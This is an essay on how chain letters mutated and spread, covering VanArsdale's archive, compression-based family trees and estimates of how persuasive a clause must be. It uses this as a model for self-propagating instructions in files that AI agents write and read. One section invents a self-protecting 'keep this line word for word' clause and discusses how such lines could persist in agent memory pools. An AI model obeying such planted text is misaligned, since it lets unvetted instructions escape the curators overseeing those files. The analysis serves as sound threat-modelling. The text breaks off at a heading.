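# Chain letters and memes as a model for instructions that spread themselves among AI agents

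## What is a chain letter, and what would be its counterpart among AI agents?

A chain letter is a text that explicitly asks its reader to copy it and distribute the copies. The most familiar kind, the luck letter, also promises good fortune to readers who obey and hints at disaster for those who don't. People posted luck letters in enormous numbers through the twentieth century, even though clergy and newspapers condemned them and copying them brought no benefit. Folklorists were interested because ordinary people kept the tradition going with no author or institution in charge. Hundreds of dated copies survive, so researchers can trace how the wording changed from decade to decade and ask which changes led people to make more copies. The same question now applies to the notes and instructions that AI systems write and other AI systems later read.

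### A letter from 1974

In October 1974 the American Folklife Center at the Library of Congress collected a typed page with a long list of senders' names at the bottom. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) uses it as the standard example of the "Death-Lottery" type. VanArsdale began collecting chain letters in 1973, and his online archive holds more than 900 of them. He calls the type "Death-Lottery" because around 1973 somebody put two older luck letters on a single page, one with a story about a death and one with a story about a lottery. The combined letter still gives two origins, the Netherlands in the top half and a missionary in Venezuela in the bottom half.

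The opening line presents the page as a prayer for good luck, but the page contains no prayer. A 1959 relative of the top half had the title "Think a prayer" above a garbled verse from Proverbs. The 1974 copy has no title, so the word "prayer" is a leftover. Titles matter because most recipients decide within seconds whether to throw the letter away, and VanArsdale thinks they decide largely by what is at the top.

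The letter's copy quota, the number of copies each reader must make, is 20. The deadline is 95 hours, almost certainly a mistake for the 96 that is normal in this type of letter. The reader should choose "people you think need good luck", send no money, and not keep the letter. The letter promises that luck will arrive by post within nine days.

The rest is six testimonials, stories about earlier recipients. An officer received $70,000. Don Elliot received $160,000 and lost it because he broke the chain. General Walsh, in the Philippines, won $775,000, failed to circulate the letter and died six days after receiving it. In the bottom half, Constantine Dies had his secretary make 20 copies and won a $2 million lottery. Carlos Brandt, an office employee, mislaid the letter and lost his job, then found the letter, sent out his 20 copies and got a better job. Zorin Barrachilli did not believe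 the letter, threw it away and died nine days later.

The 1974 letter doesn't threaten the reader directly. A luck letter from 1922 did, with "BAD LUCK" in capitals for whoever broke the chain. In the 1974 letter, the reader has to infer the threat from the stories about Elliot, Walsh and Barrachilli. The stories also cover most of the ways a recipient might respond, including complying (folklorists' term for sending copies on), forgetting and scoffing. Brandt's story even gives people who have missed the deadline a reason to send the copies late.

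The page contains nothing else, no news or advice that would be useful without the chain. VanArsdale writes that chain letters are "designed" to replicate, not to help anyone. He puts "designed" in quotation marks because no single person designed them.

### Two definitions

VanArsdale defines a chain letter as any letter that explicitly asks its recipient to make or buy copies of it and distribute them. The definition covers luck letters, petitions, recipe exchanges, money schemes and letters that ask for donations, but not parodies, which contain no serious request for copies. He sorts his archive into nine categories by the main motive for sending copies.

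The American folklorist Alan Dundes proposed a fuller breakdown in 1966. *Remarks on the Historic-Geographic Method and Structuralism in Folklore Studies* (Seljamaa, 2008) lists his four standard components: a statement that the letter is a chain letter; an order to send copies to a specific number of people, sometimes within a set time; a description of the good things that will happen if the reader obeys; and a warning of the bad things that will happen otherwise. The 1974 letter has all four, though the word "chain" first appears halfway down the page, in the story of Don Elliot, and the testimonials supply most of the last two components.

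Dundes wanted to define the genre by its internal structure alone. Ten years later Michael Preston, another folklorist, replied that the outline was mostly adequate but needed some modification, because chain letters and their senders' motives vary so much. He had a point, since some chain letters don't need a curse. An 1888 letter that solicited dimes for the schooling of poor children in the Cumberlands asked for four copies and promised a blessing to those who complied, and a recipe exchange offers recipes. The broader definition is better for other kinds of text because it isolates the essential part of a chain letter, here called the copying clause, which asks the reader to reproduce the text or pass it on. Promises, threats and testimonials are ways to get people to act on that clause, and different readers might need different ones or none.

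### A short history

Promising readers a reward for copying a text is a very old practice. The Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture that survives in a printed edition of 868, offers merit to those who circulate it. In Europe the main forerunner of the chain letter was the Letter from Heaven, a Christian text attributed to God or Jesus. The oldest one to survive in full is in Latin and dates from the late sixth century; St Boniface called it the "bungling work of a madman or the devil himself". An English version of 1795, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Before Chain Letters Swept the Internet, They Raised Funds for Orphans*, promises pardon to whoever publishes it and plagues to whoever disbelieves it, his children and his cattle included. Most of these letters included a request to "publish" them but did not specify a number of copies. According to Seljamaa, Walter Anderson, who studied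 Estonian chain letters in the 1930s, held that chain letters differ from Letters from Heaven because they are short and replace the general appeal to spread the text with a strict instruction to make a set number of copies within a set number of days.

Letters with instructions to make a fixed number of copies had appeared in the United States by 1888, when a Methodist training school in Chicago used one to raise funds. The earliest American luck letter in VanArsdale's archive is postmarked Leeds, Maine, 6 January 1906. It consists of a brief prayer and a request for nine copies, one a day. Money letters followed in spring 1935 with "Send-a-Dime", which an unknown author adapted from an existing luck letter. The recipient posted ten cents to the name at the top of a list, crossed that name out, added his or her own at the bottom and sent the new list to five people. If nobody dropped out,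 a name would reach the top of 15,625 letters (five to the sixth power) and earn its owner $1,562.50. But people did drop out, and the craze collapsed within weeks.

Until the 1970s most people copied luck letters by hand or on a typewriter. Then they switched to office photocopiers, and quotas of 20 or more copies became standard, although the earliest known letter with a quota of 20 dates from 1959, the year the first plain-paper copier went on sale. VanArsdale estimates that American adults received about 2.2 billion luck letters between 1970 and 2000, but this is a rough figure based on little more than a guess of a dozen letters per adult. When chain letters moved to email, accidental changes became rare because forwarding normally reproduces a message exactly. Paper luck letters almost disappeared after 2000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Smithsonian magazine found people forwarding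 recipe chains and photo challenges again, mostly without threats.

### Memes, replicators and selection

In 1976 the British biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation or copying, such as a tune or a catchphrase. A whole chain letter can count as a meme, and so can a single clause in it. The clause is often the more useful unit because people sometimes copy a sentence or a story from one letter into another.

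"Replicator" is the stricter term, meaning anything whose copies inherit its features and whose features affect how often it is copied. A luck letter can be a replicator, but a shopping receipt is not one, even if somebody photocopies it a thousand times, because nothing written on it makes another photocopy more likely.

Biologists usually discuss the variation, inheritance and selection of replicators together. Variation means that copies differ. Inheritance means that copies of a changed version keep the change. Selection means that some versions leave more copies than others because of what they contain. All three can occur without genes and without anyone intending the outcome.

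A copying error may have helped spread the Leeds letter and its relatives, which collectors call the "Ancient Prayer". Readers were supposed to send one copy a day, starting on the day they received it. At some point a copyist wrote "stating" instead of "starting", so the sentence seemed to ask for a date, and on a postcard of 1910 a recipient wrote in October 6. Within a few years, cards with the misspelling and a date of receipt were common. VanArsdale suggests this was probably because the date reminded the next reader that the deadline was running, whereas someone with an undated card could forget about it until the nine days had passed and nothing bad had happened. No one can now test this explanation.

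Inheritance is easier to document. In a chain letter posted in New Jersey in 1959, General Walsh loses his life in the Philippines six days after receiving the letter, and the 1974 letter repeats the story. In a 1989 letter, Gene Welch loses his wife after 51 days while in the Philippines. "Life" has become "wife", and "51" is very likely a misreading of a blurred "six". Such resemblances are good enough evidence of descent that three researchers later used them to draw up a family tree of 33 Death-Lottery letters.

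VanArsdale judges that most successful changes to the letters were made deliberately, by people who wanted to improve the letter or thought a new line would be a good idea. These people usually did not foresee why their change would work. So "nobody intended it" can be true of the tradition as a whole even where somebody intended each edit, and the phrase matters for AI in that sense.

### The counterpart among agents

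Here, an agent is a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more of it) that acts over many steps with tools and can read and write files. Suppose an agent spends an hour repairing some software and, before it stops, saves what it found out in a file. The file may hold a memory note, a "skill" (a reusable set of directions for one type of task), or a prompt (text that another model receives at the start of its work and treats as its instructions). The next week, an agent with no other record of that hour opens the file, takes it as guidance, and perhaps adds to it, shortens it or copies parts of it into a new file.

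An instruction pool is a set of agent-written texts that later agents read in this way. A curator determines which texts in the pool to keep, merge, rewrite or delete. The curator can be a person, a model or a simple rule such as "drop the oldest entries when the file gets too long".

Here are two lines that an agent might leave in such a file, both invented:

"The tests fail unless the database is running, so start the database first."

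"Keep this line word for word whenever you shorten or reorganise this file."

The line about the database saves trouble for agents that read it, so if it lasts, the natural explanation is that agents or curators found it worth keeping. The other line doesn't help with any task. It can only affect whether it survives the next clean-up. It is a retention clause, a part of a text where the reader is asked or pressured to keep the text or not to alter it.

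The retention clause tells agents to keep the line, while the 1974 typist told readers not to keep the page, but both instructions help the text reach new readers. A paper letter has to be passed on, because nobody else will read it in a drawer. A line in a shared file gets a new reader every time an agent opens the file, as long as the line is still there. VanArsdale already uses "retention" for paper letters, meaning that a letter is kept undamaged and available for copying, and he regards immediate discard as the great obstacle for any chain letter.

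Paper texts also contain retention clauses. A love charm that teenage girls passed around classrooms in the 1990s began by telling the reader that she had to keep it because she had touched it. The Book of Revelation ends by threatening plagues against anyone who adds to its words. Many copies of one Letter from Heaven end by promising goodness and prosperity to any house where a copy lies. In 1884, a newspaper editor said the people who sold copies had added that line.

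He may well have been right, and the equivalent among agents would be a person deliberately planting a self-protecting line in a pool. A retention clause can also be sensible, as when an engineer writes "do not delete, the auditors need this". The harder case is a clause that nobody planted and that has no good reason behind it. Agents write many notes in varying words, and a few happen to include a phrase about always keeping them. When the curator trims the file, it cuts those notes slightly less often than the rest. The surviving notes carry over to the next version, agents imitate their style in new notes, and the cycle repeats. Could lines whose only content is that somebody must keep them become common in this way, without anybody wanting them?

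Chain letters can't show whether a model tidying a file would give any weight to a plea to keep one line, because their readers were people with jobs to lose and lotteries to hope for. A curator that keeps only what helps agents finish their tasks would have no use for such a line. Complying does look easier for an agent, though, since a retention clause only requires it to leave a line alone. In 1932 the stamps for nine copies of a luck letter cost 27 cents, over four dollars in 2015 money, and the sender still had to write out the copies. The letters relied on stories of a dead general or a lottery win to get people to go to that trouble.

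## What do the family trees of chain letters show?

*Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) reconstructs the descent of 33 Death-Lottery letters that Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, collected between 1980 and 1995. Bennett, the computer scientist Ming Li and Li's colleague Bin Ma wanted to test the methods biologists use to infer a phylogeny, a family tree showing which organisms or texts descend from which. Chain letters suit this test because anyone can read them and judge whether a proposed tree makes sense, which few people can do with genomes.

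The letters average about 2,000 characters, roughly the length of a gene. They have 15 different titles, 23 names for the office employee who lost his job and 25 names for the missionary who supposedly wrote the original. Nearly all are faded photocopies of typed pages. The researchers inferred that people photocopied a letter for several generations until it was barely legible, and then someone retyped it and made new mistakes. VanArsdale puts the limit at around 15 generations of photocopying. The wording would therefore have stayed fixed for a while and then changed in several places when someone retyped the letter.

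The researchers retyped the letters in lower case and dropped the dates, marginal notes and line breaks. Each letter became a single string of characters, arbitrarily labeled from L1 to L33.

### Why the usual method failed

Biologists often start with multiple alignment, which lines up as many matching stretches of all the texts as possible. Another program then builds a tree from how much each pair of texts matches. But alignment only finds matches that come in the same order, and in L12 and L26 somebody had rearranged the sentences.

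The researchers left those two out and aligned the other 31. The tree still looked wrong, because it made L6, L7 and L13 close relatives when what they mainly shared was being short. Short letters have less text in which to differ, so a plain count of differences makes any two of them look close. The same problem arises with short genomes.

### Measuring kinship by compression

Their replacement relies on file compression. A program such as zip shrinks a file by storing repeated text only once, in a form from which another program can rebuild the original exactly. The compressed size of a letter is therefore a fair estimate of how much information it contains.

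Call the compressed size of letter A i(A), and that of letter B i(B). Now put the two letters end to end in a single file and compress that, which gives i(AB). If B repeats much of A, the program stores the shared phrases once, and the joint file comes out smaller than the two separate files added together. The saving is an estimate of what the letters share. Dividing it by the size of the joint file gives their relatedness, which VanArsdale writes as

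r(A,B) = [i(A) + i(B) − i(AB)] / i(AB)

In an invented example, A compresses to 900 bytes, B to 800 and the two together to 1,000. The saving is 900 + 800 − 1,000 = 700 bytes, so r is 700/1,000, or 0.7. If the letters had nothing in common, the joint file would take 1,700 bytes and r would be 0. If B were an exact copy of A, all three sizes would be 900 and r would be 1.

The division corrects for length. For example, two long letters of 1,000 bytes each might compress together to 1,200 bytes, and two short letters of 400 bytes each might compress together to 600. In both pairs the second letter adds 200 bytes of new material, so counting differences would make the pairs look equally close. The formula gives 800/1,200, or 0.67, for the long letters and 200/600, or 0.33, for the short ones. Reordering sentences also has little effect on the result, because the program can find a repeated phrase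 anywhere in the file.

The result depends on the compression program. An ideal one would shrink every file to its smallest possible size, called its Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians have proved that no program can compute this in general. Bennett and colleagues used GenCompress, which Xin Chen had written for DNA. The choice may not matter much. *The similarity metric*, a paper on the mathematics behind the method, reports that two general-purpose compressors produced the same tree of mammals as GenCompress.

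### From distances to a tree

Thirty-three letters make 528 pairs, and the program calculates a value for each pair. The University of Waterloo's *Phylogeny*, a set of lecture slides that uses the letters as its running example, turns these values into distances (0 for identical letters, 1 for unrelated ones) and then applies neighbour joining. This procedure picks two letters that are close to each other, allowing for how far each is from all the rest. It replaces them with a point representing their common ancestor, calculates that point's distance from every other letter, and repeats with one item fewer. If letters i and j are 0.3 apart, and letter k is 0.5 from i and 0.6 from j, the new point is (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.4 from k.

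The finished diagram shows which letters are related, but not where the tree begins. For their tree of mammals, the researchers used a chicken to set the starting point, since its line split off before the mammals diverged from one another. They had no equivalent for the letters, so they placed the root by hand near L15, which was dated close to the start of the collecting period.

Most of the letters are undated because Bennett didn't record when they arrived. The researchers argued that the letters nearest the root were the oldest, partly because the two dated letters in that group, L4 and L15, were the earliest of the 14 dated letters. Of the two, only L4 supports the argument, since the researchers had used L15's date to choose the root. They also found that the title and the office employee's name vary most in this group, as one would expect from a time when photocopiers were scarcer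 and people retyped letters more often.

They then checked the tree against particular phrases. In a "perfect" phylogeny, all the texts that share a form of some feature sit together in one connected part of the tree, so each new form needs to have arisen only once. The chain-letter tree came close. For instance, letters with the line "provided you in turn send it back out" form one group, and so do letters that claim to come from New England instead of the Netherlands.

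This is better evidence than it might seem. The check isn't independent of the tree, because the strings the program compressed included the phrases, but "New England" is only 11 characters out of 2,000 and has very little effect on the compressed size. If people had freely mixed sentences from different letters, many such small features would be scattered across the tree.

VanArsdale, who had not worked on the study, examined the 33 letters and was impressed by the tree, especially its outermost branches. L16, L24 and L27 all have "George Welch" where related letters have "Gene Welch", and L16 alone has the missionary coming from South Africa instead of South America. The tree pairs L24 with L27 and puts L16 next to them.

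### What stayed the same and what drifted

The researchers then compared how often different parts of the letter changed. In an enzyme, the few sites that do the chemical work hardly vary between species, while the rest of the molecule varies more. Bennett and colleagues report a similar pattern in the letters. The parts a letter needs to keep going, such as the request for copies, did not mutate at all. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain varied more. Unfamiliar names and sums of money varied most: the office employee appears as Brandt, Craduit, Dabbitt, Daddian, Raditt and Depot, and the general's winnings range from $1,755 to $7,775,000.

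A phrase could stay the same for decades for two reasons, and the 33 letters can't fully separate them. The first is that a typist who garbles a sentence with a clear meaning is likely to notice and correct it, whereas a typist who sees "Dadditt" has no way to know it should be "Brandt". The second is that typists do damage the important sentences, but the damaged letters leave few descendants. A letter that had lost its request for copies would hardly ever have reached Bennett. VanArsdale's larger archive has some evidence for the second explanation. One Death-Lottery letter from 1987 asks for ten copies where the others ask for 20, and he never found another paper letter of the type that did. That version seems not to have spread, though a single letter is weak evidence.

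A death is not one of the fixed parts. Nobody dies in L12 or L26, and both were still circulating. VanArsdale found that copyists in several separate lineages had cut the story of the unbeliever who throws the letter away and dies, presumably because they thought it was cruel.

Some changes came in pairs. In the letters where the general's lost "life" has become a lost "wife", the money also arrives "before her death" instead of "before his death". The story would not make sense if only one of these words had changed. Similarly, two genetic mutations can be harmless together even though each would be harmful alone. Paired changes could have arisen more easily in the letters than in a genome, since a single typist who misread "life" as "wife" could have changed the pronoun to match a line later.

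A slip of this kind can also lead to a much longer addition. In some later letters Welch's wife wins $50,000 in a lottery, and a new sentence explains that the money passed to him four days after he decided to post the letter. VanArsdale suggests that somebody once typed "she" for "he", which left it unclear whether Welch ever got the money, and that a later copyist added the sentence to clear this up. He has no copy of the intermediate version, so this is a guess.

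### Text that moved between lineages

This kind of family tree assumes that each letter has one parent, but L28 did not fit. It belongs to a group in which the officer in the opening story receives $470,000 or $470, but in L28 he gets $70,000, as in older letters. It also has "Gen. Welch", which otherwise occurs only near the root. It includes the story of a California woman whose car needed expensive repairs, but lacks the "51 days" that usually goes with that story. A neighbouring letter, L21, has neither the car nor the 51 days. Bennett and colleagues could not explain all this by descent alone. They concluded that whoever composed L28 (or possibly L21) combined text from two letters, much as bacteria can pick up genes from other species.

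VanArsdale's archive explains part of the puzzle without any borrowing. His earliest letter with the car story, from 1988, still has "six days", so the car story came before the 51 days. L28 could descend from a letter written between those two changes, and L21 from one written before the car story was added. The $70,000 and "Gen. Welch" could be retyping errors, since "Gen." differs from "Gene" by one character and $70,000 differs from $470,000 by one digit. VanArsdale warns against using sums of money and many name variants as evidence of kinship because they arise independently.

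A copyist could also have restored the general from memory. On the *Chain Letters Home Page* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 1999), where the researchers posted the letters, a reader named Sonia describes showing a friend her copy, which placed "Gene Wall" in the Philippines. The friend objected that the name should be General Walsh and that the letter was a fake. Someone like that friend might well have put the general back when typing a new copy, without having a second letter.

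So L28 is weaker evidence of borrowing than it first appears, but borrowing certainly happened. By the 1990s most letters carried one of two titles, "With love all things are possible" or "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic". Then some began to carry both. Two people would not write the same whole sentence by chance, so one of the titles must have been copied from another letter. VanArsdale compared 25 letters onto which someone had copied one of these titles, and concluded from their other details that this had happened at least five separate times. Of the 28 Death-Lottery letters he has from 1996 and 1997, 15 descend from one of these hybrids, so a tree of letters from those years would be harder to trust than Bennett's, most of whose letters are older.

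### Love or Kiss?

The origin of the two titles is disputed. In the tree, the titles run in order from an older verse about trusting in the Lord to "And all things whatever ye shall ask in prayer, believing, ye shall receive", then Love, then Kiss. The researchers saw support for this order in Gene Welch's winnings. The sum is $775,000 in letters from before the Love title, $7,755,000 in Love letters and $7,755 in nearly all Kiss letters. A copyist could easily turn the first sum into the second by adding a digit, and the second into the third by dropping three zeros. If Kiss had come before Love, the sum would have had to shrink from $775,000 to $7,755 and then grow a thousandfold.

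VanArsdale thinks neither title descends from the other. Three of his 181 letters of the type, from February, April and May 1983, have no title but are otherwise almost identical to both the Love letters and the Kiss letters, down to phrases such as "The original copy is in New England". His earliest Love letter dates from June 1983 and his earliest Kiss letter from October. He believes a title fell off the top of a photocopy, the untitled letter spread, and people then added Love to one copy and Kiss to another. None of Bennett's 33 letters represented this untitled stage, so the tree couldn't include it.

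He also argues that the compression measure would have gone wrong even if the sample had included untitled letters. The Love title is 35 characters long and the Kiss title 61. Suppose the untitled letter compresses to 900 bytes, the Love title adds 20 and the Kiss title adds 35 (these sizes are again invented). The untitled letter's relatedness is then 900/920, or 0.98, to the Love letter and 900/935, or 0.96, to the Kiss letter. Both letters are one edit away from the untitled one, but Love comes out closer because its title is shorter. He would leave titles out of the calculation.

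The untitled letters are a stronger argument than the longer title. Neighbour joining can cope with branches of different lengths, so a longer title alone would not necessarily put Kiss in the wrong place. But if the untitled letters are what they appear to be, the tree is missing the common parent, and no measure of distance can supply it. The sums of money don't show that Love came first, since details like these change back and forth.

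VanArsdale grants that other histories are about as likely as his, and he cannot easily explain why some letters have "this paper" where others have "this letter". He had thought that the "believing" verse played no part in the ancestry of Love and Kiss. He changed his mind when he noticed that two letters with that verse contain the wording "Please send 20 copies of the letter and see what happens", a small variation that all the untitled, Love and Kiss letters in his comparison share.

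### Is it a family tree at all?

*Phylogenetics of chain letters* (2019), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, objects to the whole procedure. Biologists normally begin by defining characters, features that each organism has in one form or another, and a model of how they change. Bennett and colleagues built their tree without defining either, even though only some similarities are evidence of close kinship. Two letters that both contain "New England" share a change, so they probably share the ancestor in which it happened, whereas two that both contain "the Netherlands" may only have kept a phrase that every letter once had. A compression program counts both kinds of similarity alike.

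The post's next analysis used the same similarity data with NeighborNet, a method that can draw a web where the data don't fit a branching tree. The relationships were not particularly tree-like. A few groups were reasonably clear, but several letters, including L2, L13, L23 and L31, had no obvious place, and much of the information in each letter was unique to it. The post concludes that nobody knows whether the published diagram is a phylogeny.

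The researchers did without characters because, according to the Waterloo slides, nobody can say in advance which features of a chain letter, or of a whole genome, ought to count as characters. Leaving the choice to a program at least keeps researchers from picking the features that suit their theory. The method has had mixed results elsewhere. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) reports a test with 25 compressors on six sets of biological data and describes the method as robust and competitive with existing techniques. *MIC* (2008), which built trees of 34 mammals in a similar way, got the overall structure right but put the guinea pig with the bat and the elephant with the platypus. When Italian researchers applied a related method to 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English came out as a Romance language because it has borrowed so many French words.

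The blog's "unknown" seems too strong for the chain letters, given how well particular phrases line up with the branches and how many small details VanArsdale confirmed. Those details mostly concern letters that are close to each other. The order of the older branches, where the Love and Kiss dispute arose, is less secure. As a compromise, VanArsdale has suggested that a researcher list the phrases that vary and replace each version with a short code, which would be longer if the version is unlikely to have arisen twice. The program would then compare the codes, so a 61-character title would not get too much weight.

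### Why a tree can't pick out the winning clause

Even a perfect tree would not explain why some wordings replaced others. At the point where the Love title appears in Bennett's tree, the Netherlands also becomes New England, General Welch becomes Gene, and a sentence forbidding anyone to break the chain disappears. Every later letter inherits all four changes. If the title persuaded readers to make copies, the other three became common only because they were in the same letter. But the tree would look the same if the change to New England had persuaded readers instead.

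More letters can sometimes separate the changes in a bundle. The untitled letters show that New England was there before either title, and the 1988 letter shows that the car story was there before the 51 days. Knowing the order rules out some explanations, because a change that arrived after a letter had begun to spread can't have started the spread, but it can't confirm the explanations that remain. VanArsdale could go further with the 51 days because many of his letters have dates. Letters with the car story and the older "six days" were still circulating in 1996 and 1997, so the new number had not replaced them. Learning whether a clause helped a letter spread requires counting letters with and without it, year by year, and then finding a reason why readers would have responded to it.

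The same difficulty would apply to an instruction pool, though descent could be easier to trace there if whoever runs the pool keeps the old versions of its files. Suppose a line reading "keep this word for word" has survived twenty rewrites intact while the notes around it changed. The agents may have obeyed the line, or they may have kept it only because it was attached to a useful note. To find out, one would need copies of the same note with and without the line, much as the untitled letters of 1983 can be compared with letters that differ from them in little but a title.

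## Which clauses made chain letters spread, and how large was the advantage?

A family tree shows the order in which clauses appeared, but finding out which ones helped the letters spread requires counting letters over time. VanArsdale has done this with the 570 dated luck letters in his archive. He has also calculated that a letter has to be only slightly more persuasive than its rivals to replace them.

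### One more reader in a hundred

The calculation starts with the time a letter takes to get from one reader to the next. Some Death-Lottery letters have a column of dates because each recipient added the day the letter arrived. One letter has 72 dates between August 1979 and December 1980, averaging 7.0 days apart, and another has 34 dates averaging 7.8 days apart. These gaps fit the instructions, since a reader who took the full 96 hours to post the copies would reach the next readers after about a week.

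Suppose 100 people receive a letter with a quota of 20, and five of them send all their copies. Those five send 100 new letters, so the number of letters stays the same from week to week. The reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy leads to in one generation, is 100/100, or 1.0. If somebody then adds a line that persuades one more reader in every hundred, six people send 120 letters and the reproduction number rises to 1.2.

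Growth of 20% a week is a factor of 1.0264 a day, which doubles the number of letters about every 27 days. If the person who added the line sent out 20 copies, then after 540 days there would be 20 × 1.0264^540, or about 26 million, in circulation, equal to 15% of the number of American adults in 1980. Growth would slow before then as people tired of the letter, but a new version could overtake an old one within two years. VanArsdale calls this the "One-in-a-Hundred Rule".

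The name makes the advantage sound smaller than it is, because going from five compliant readers in a hundred to six is an increase of a fifth. The advantage also depends on the quota. When letters asked for five copies, 20 readers in a hundred had to comply to keep circulation steady, and one more would have raised the reproduction number only to 1.05, which means doubling in about 14 weeks. Nobody observed the figure of five readers in a hundred. It assumes that circulation was steady and that everyone who complied sent the full quota, but VanArsdale thinks many people sent fewer copies. If the typical complier sent ten, one extra complier in a hundred readers would give a reproduction number of 1.1 and a doubling time of about seven weeks.

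Meanwhile the old version declines, because people who have just sent out 20 copies of one luck letter are unlikely to do it again for another. VanArsdale calls this effect immunization. If one in ten of the people who would have copied the old letter has already copied the new one, the old letter's reproduction number drops to 0.9 and its circulation halves every 46 days. He estimates that about 1.3 million luck letters were circulating at any time between 1970 and 2000. If the old letter started at that number, about 5,000 copies would remain after one year and about 20 after two.

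### A postscript takes over

In May 1979 someone anonymously mailed a Death-Lottery letter to VanArsdale in California. It ended "REMEMBER NO MONEY. PLEASE DON'T IGNORE THIS. IT DOES WORK." It is the earliest letter in his archive with this three-part postscript, which nearly all later Death-Lottery letters kept, usually with "It works" as the last part. The table counts Death-Lottery letters and two rival types. One is the older death letter, which forms the top half of a Death-Lottery letter, and the other is a page with the same two halves in reverse order.

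| Years | Letters without the full postscript | Letters with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 18 | 0 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 0 |
| 1978–79 | 4 | 3 |
| 1980–81 | 0 | 8 |
| 1982–83 | 0 | 14 |
| 1984–2005 | 0 | 138 |

Some of the later letters lack part of the postscript, but VanArsdale counts them as its descendants because they share several other unusual phrases with it. For the same reason, he thinks the whole group descends from one page. The table therefore shows a capture, in which the descendants of one letter replaced all competing letters.

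How quickly the postscript spread gives a rough estimate of its advantage. Suppose it began on 20 copies among 1.3 million other letters and was on half of all letters two years later. Its ratio to the other letters must then have grown 65,000-fold in 104 weeks, or about 11% a week. If the real circulation was only a tenth as large, the growth rate is still about 9%. With a quota of 20, growth at this rate requires roughly one extra complier per 200 readers, so the advantage may have been only half of what the One-in-a-Hundred Rule assumes.

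Luck alone probably doesn't explain how quickly one letter took over. VanArsdale wonders whether such abrupt turnovers would also appear in a random simulation. Most letters leave no descendants, so even if everybody copied at random, a single lineage would eventually be the only one left. But for a million letters copied by one reader in twenty, the standard formula from population genetics gives a wait of well over a thousand years. The formula assumes that readers act independently. One person who posted thousands of copies, or a group of eager senders who all took up the same version, could have shortened the wait a great deal, though hardly to two years.

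The sample from the crucial period, 1980 and 1981, is only eight letters. If a quarter of the letters then circulating had lacked the postscript, a collector would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of finding it on all eight. Letters from the following years leave little doubt that the capture happened. VanArsdale explains in *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* that he dates letters by postmark or publication where possible, keeps the originals and double-checked every transcription.

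The way the letters reached him is a bigger problem. Newspapers were much more likely to print whole chain letters before 1960, and many early postcards survive because dealers sell them, so comparing the popularity of letters from different decades is risky. This matters less here because the letters being compared date from the same few years and are nearly identical. A folklorist probably had little reason to save a letter that ended "It works" and throw away a nearly identical one that didn't.

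### Which words did the work?

Besides the postscript, the letter of May 1979 added a condition to the promise of luck. Earlier Death-Lottery letters promised good luck within a few days of receipt. The new one promised it "provided you in turn send it back out". VanArsdale calls the older version "Copy Later", where the luck comes with the letter and the reader owes copies in return. A reader who gets no luck might reasonably feel free to do nothing. In the "Copy First" version, the reader has to send the copies to get the luck.

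The proviso may have mattered more than the postscript. When people moved the letter to email, they soon dropped the entire postscript but kept the proviso, and the email version spread widely. In the 1990s a paper version without the words "It works" also became more common, although it had gained two popular titles, which may have made up for losing those words. However, one letter from 1982 had the proviso but not the full postscript, and nothing like it turned up again.

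VanArsdale still has a plausible case for the postscript. People often glance at the end of a letter to see who sent it, so they would have learned at once from the postscript that nobody was asking them for money. "It works" also reads like a comment from somebody who has tried it. But he judges it nearly impossible to say whether the proviso or the postscript persuaded more people.

He also thinks it helped that the list of senders had already been dropped. Most Death-Lottery letters up to 1978 included this list, which each reader was supposed to update. That was easy when typing a new copy but a nuisance when photocopying. By 1979 letters without the list were circulating, and the postscript appeared on one of these.

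### Money, death and a car

The clause "Do not send money" was forty years old by then. In the spring of 1935, a restaurant owner in Denver received 2,363 Send-a-Dime letters in two days. By late May the craze was fading, and VanArsdale supposes that people were throwing away anything that looked like a chain letter. Luck letters looked very much like Send-a-Dime letters. The earliest luck letter he has with the words "Do not send money" comes from Shelby, Ohio, in 1939, and a reporter noted in 1952 that almost all luck letters had them.

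Whether readers obeyed this command made no difference to the letter's spread. VanArsdale thinks the command helped because readers could see that this was not a money letter, so fewer people threw it away unread. He may be right, but he has only 12 luck letters from 1935 to 1939, far too few to show one version replacing another. The Shelby letter also differed from its predecessors in other ways, because somebody had made it by joining two older letters. The most common luck letter of 1941 was a postcard that lacked this command. It included a story about a woman who made fun of the card and whose daughter went blind.

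The next major changes appear in a letter posted in Bloomsbury, New Jersey, in 1959. It is the first with the story of General Walsh's fortune and death, and the first to ask for 20 copies instead of five. VanArsdale thinks the two changes reinforced each other, because at least one of 20 recipients will probably have some good luck soon and may then think uneasily of the general, who had good luck too. No known letter has only one of the changes, so we can't use the archive to separate their effects.

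The quota alone makes a large difference. If a letter asks for 20 copies, five compliers in a hundred produce as many new letters as 20 would with a quota of five. The higher quota must have put many readers off, though, because the new letter did not take over quickly. Five-copy letters remained the most common type until about 1964, and the 20-copy letter led only from 1968, probably because it needed photocopiers to spread widely. The Bloomsbury letter was sent to a doctor in a hospital envelope, and VanArsdale suggests that its early readers were people with secretaries.

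He has never found a letter that threatens anyone for sending fewer copies than the quota. The letters threaten bad luck only for people who "break the chain", and a nervous reader might hope that sending one copy is enough to avoid it. He argues that this vagueness helped the letters spread. An explicit threat would have made some readers send none, and explicit permission to send one copy would have reduced the number of copies.

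The car story solved a mechanical problem, the need to retype a letter once photocopying had made it hard to read. In the story, which first appears in July 1988, a young woman in California receives a faded letter, puts off retyping it and runs into expensive car repairs. She finally retypes it and gets a new car. In VanArsdale's counts, none of the 15 letters from 1984 to 1986 with the title "With love all things are possible" has the story, while 24 of the 25 from 1990 to 1992 do. (He writes that no letter with this title lacked it after 1988, but his own table has one.)

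Some readers retyped the letter, as the young woman in the story did. One letter from 1995 adds "I have retyped it again today in 1995", and another lists 20 dates on which people had supposedly retyped it. If the story led more people to retype the letter, more copies would have stayed legible and fewer would have been thrown away. But VanArsdale thinks the mention of a car may have helped the letter spread more, because anyone who kept it past the deadline had a fair chance of some car trouble, and plenty of people wanted a new car. He tried to test the retyping explanation by comparing the print quality of letters with and without the story, but had too few letters to tell.

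### Riders

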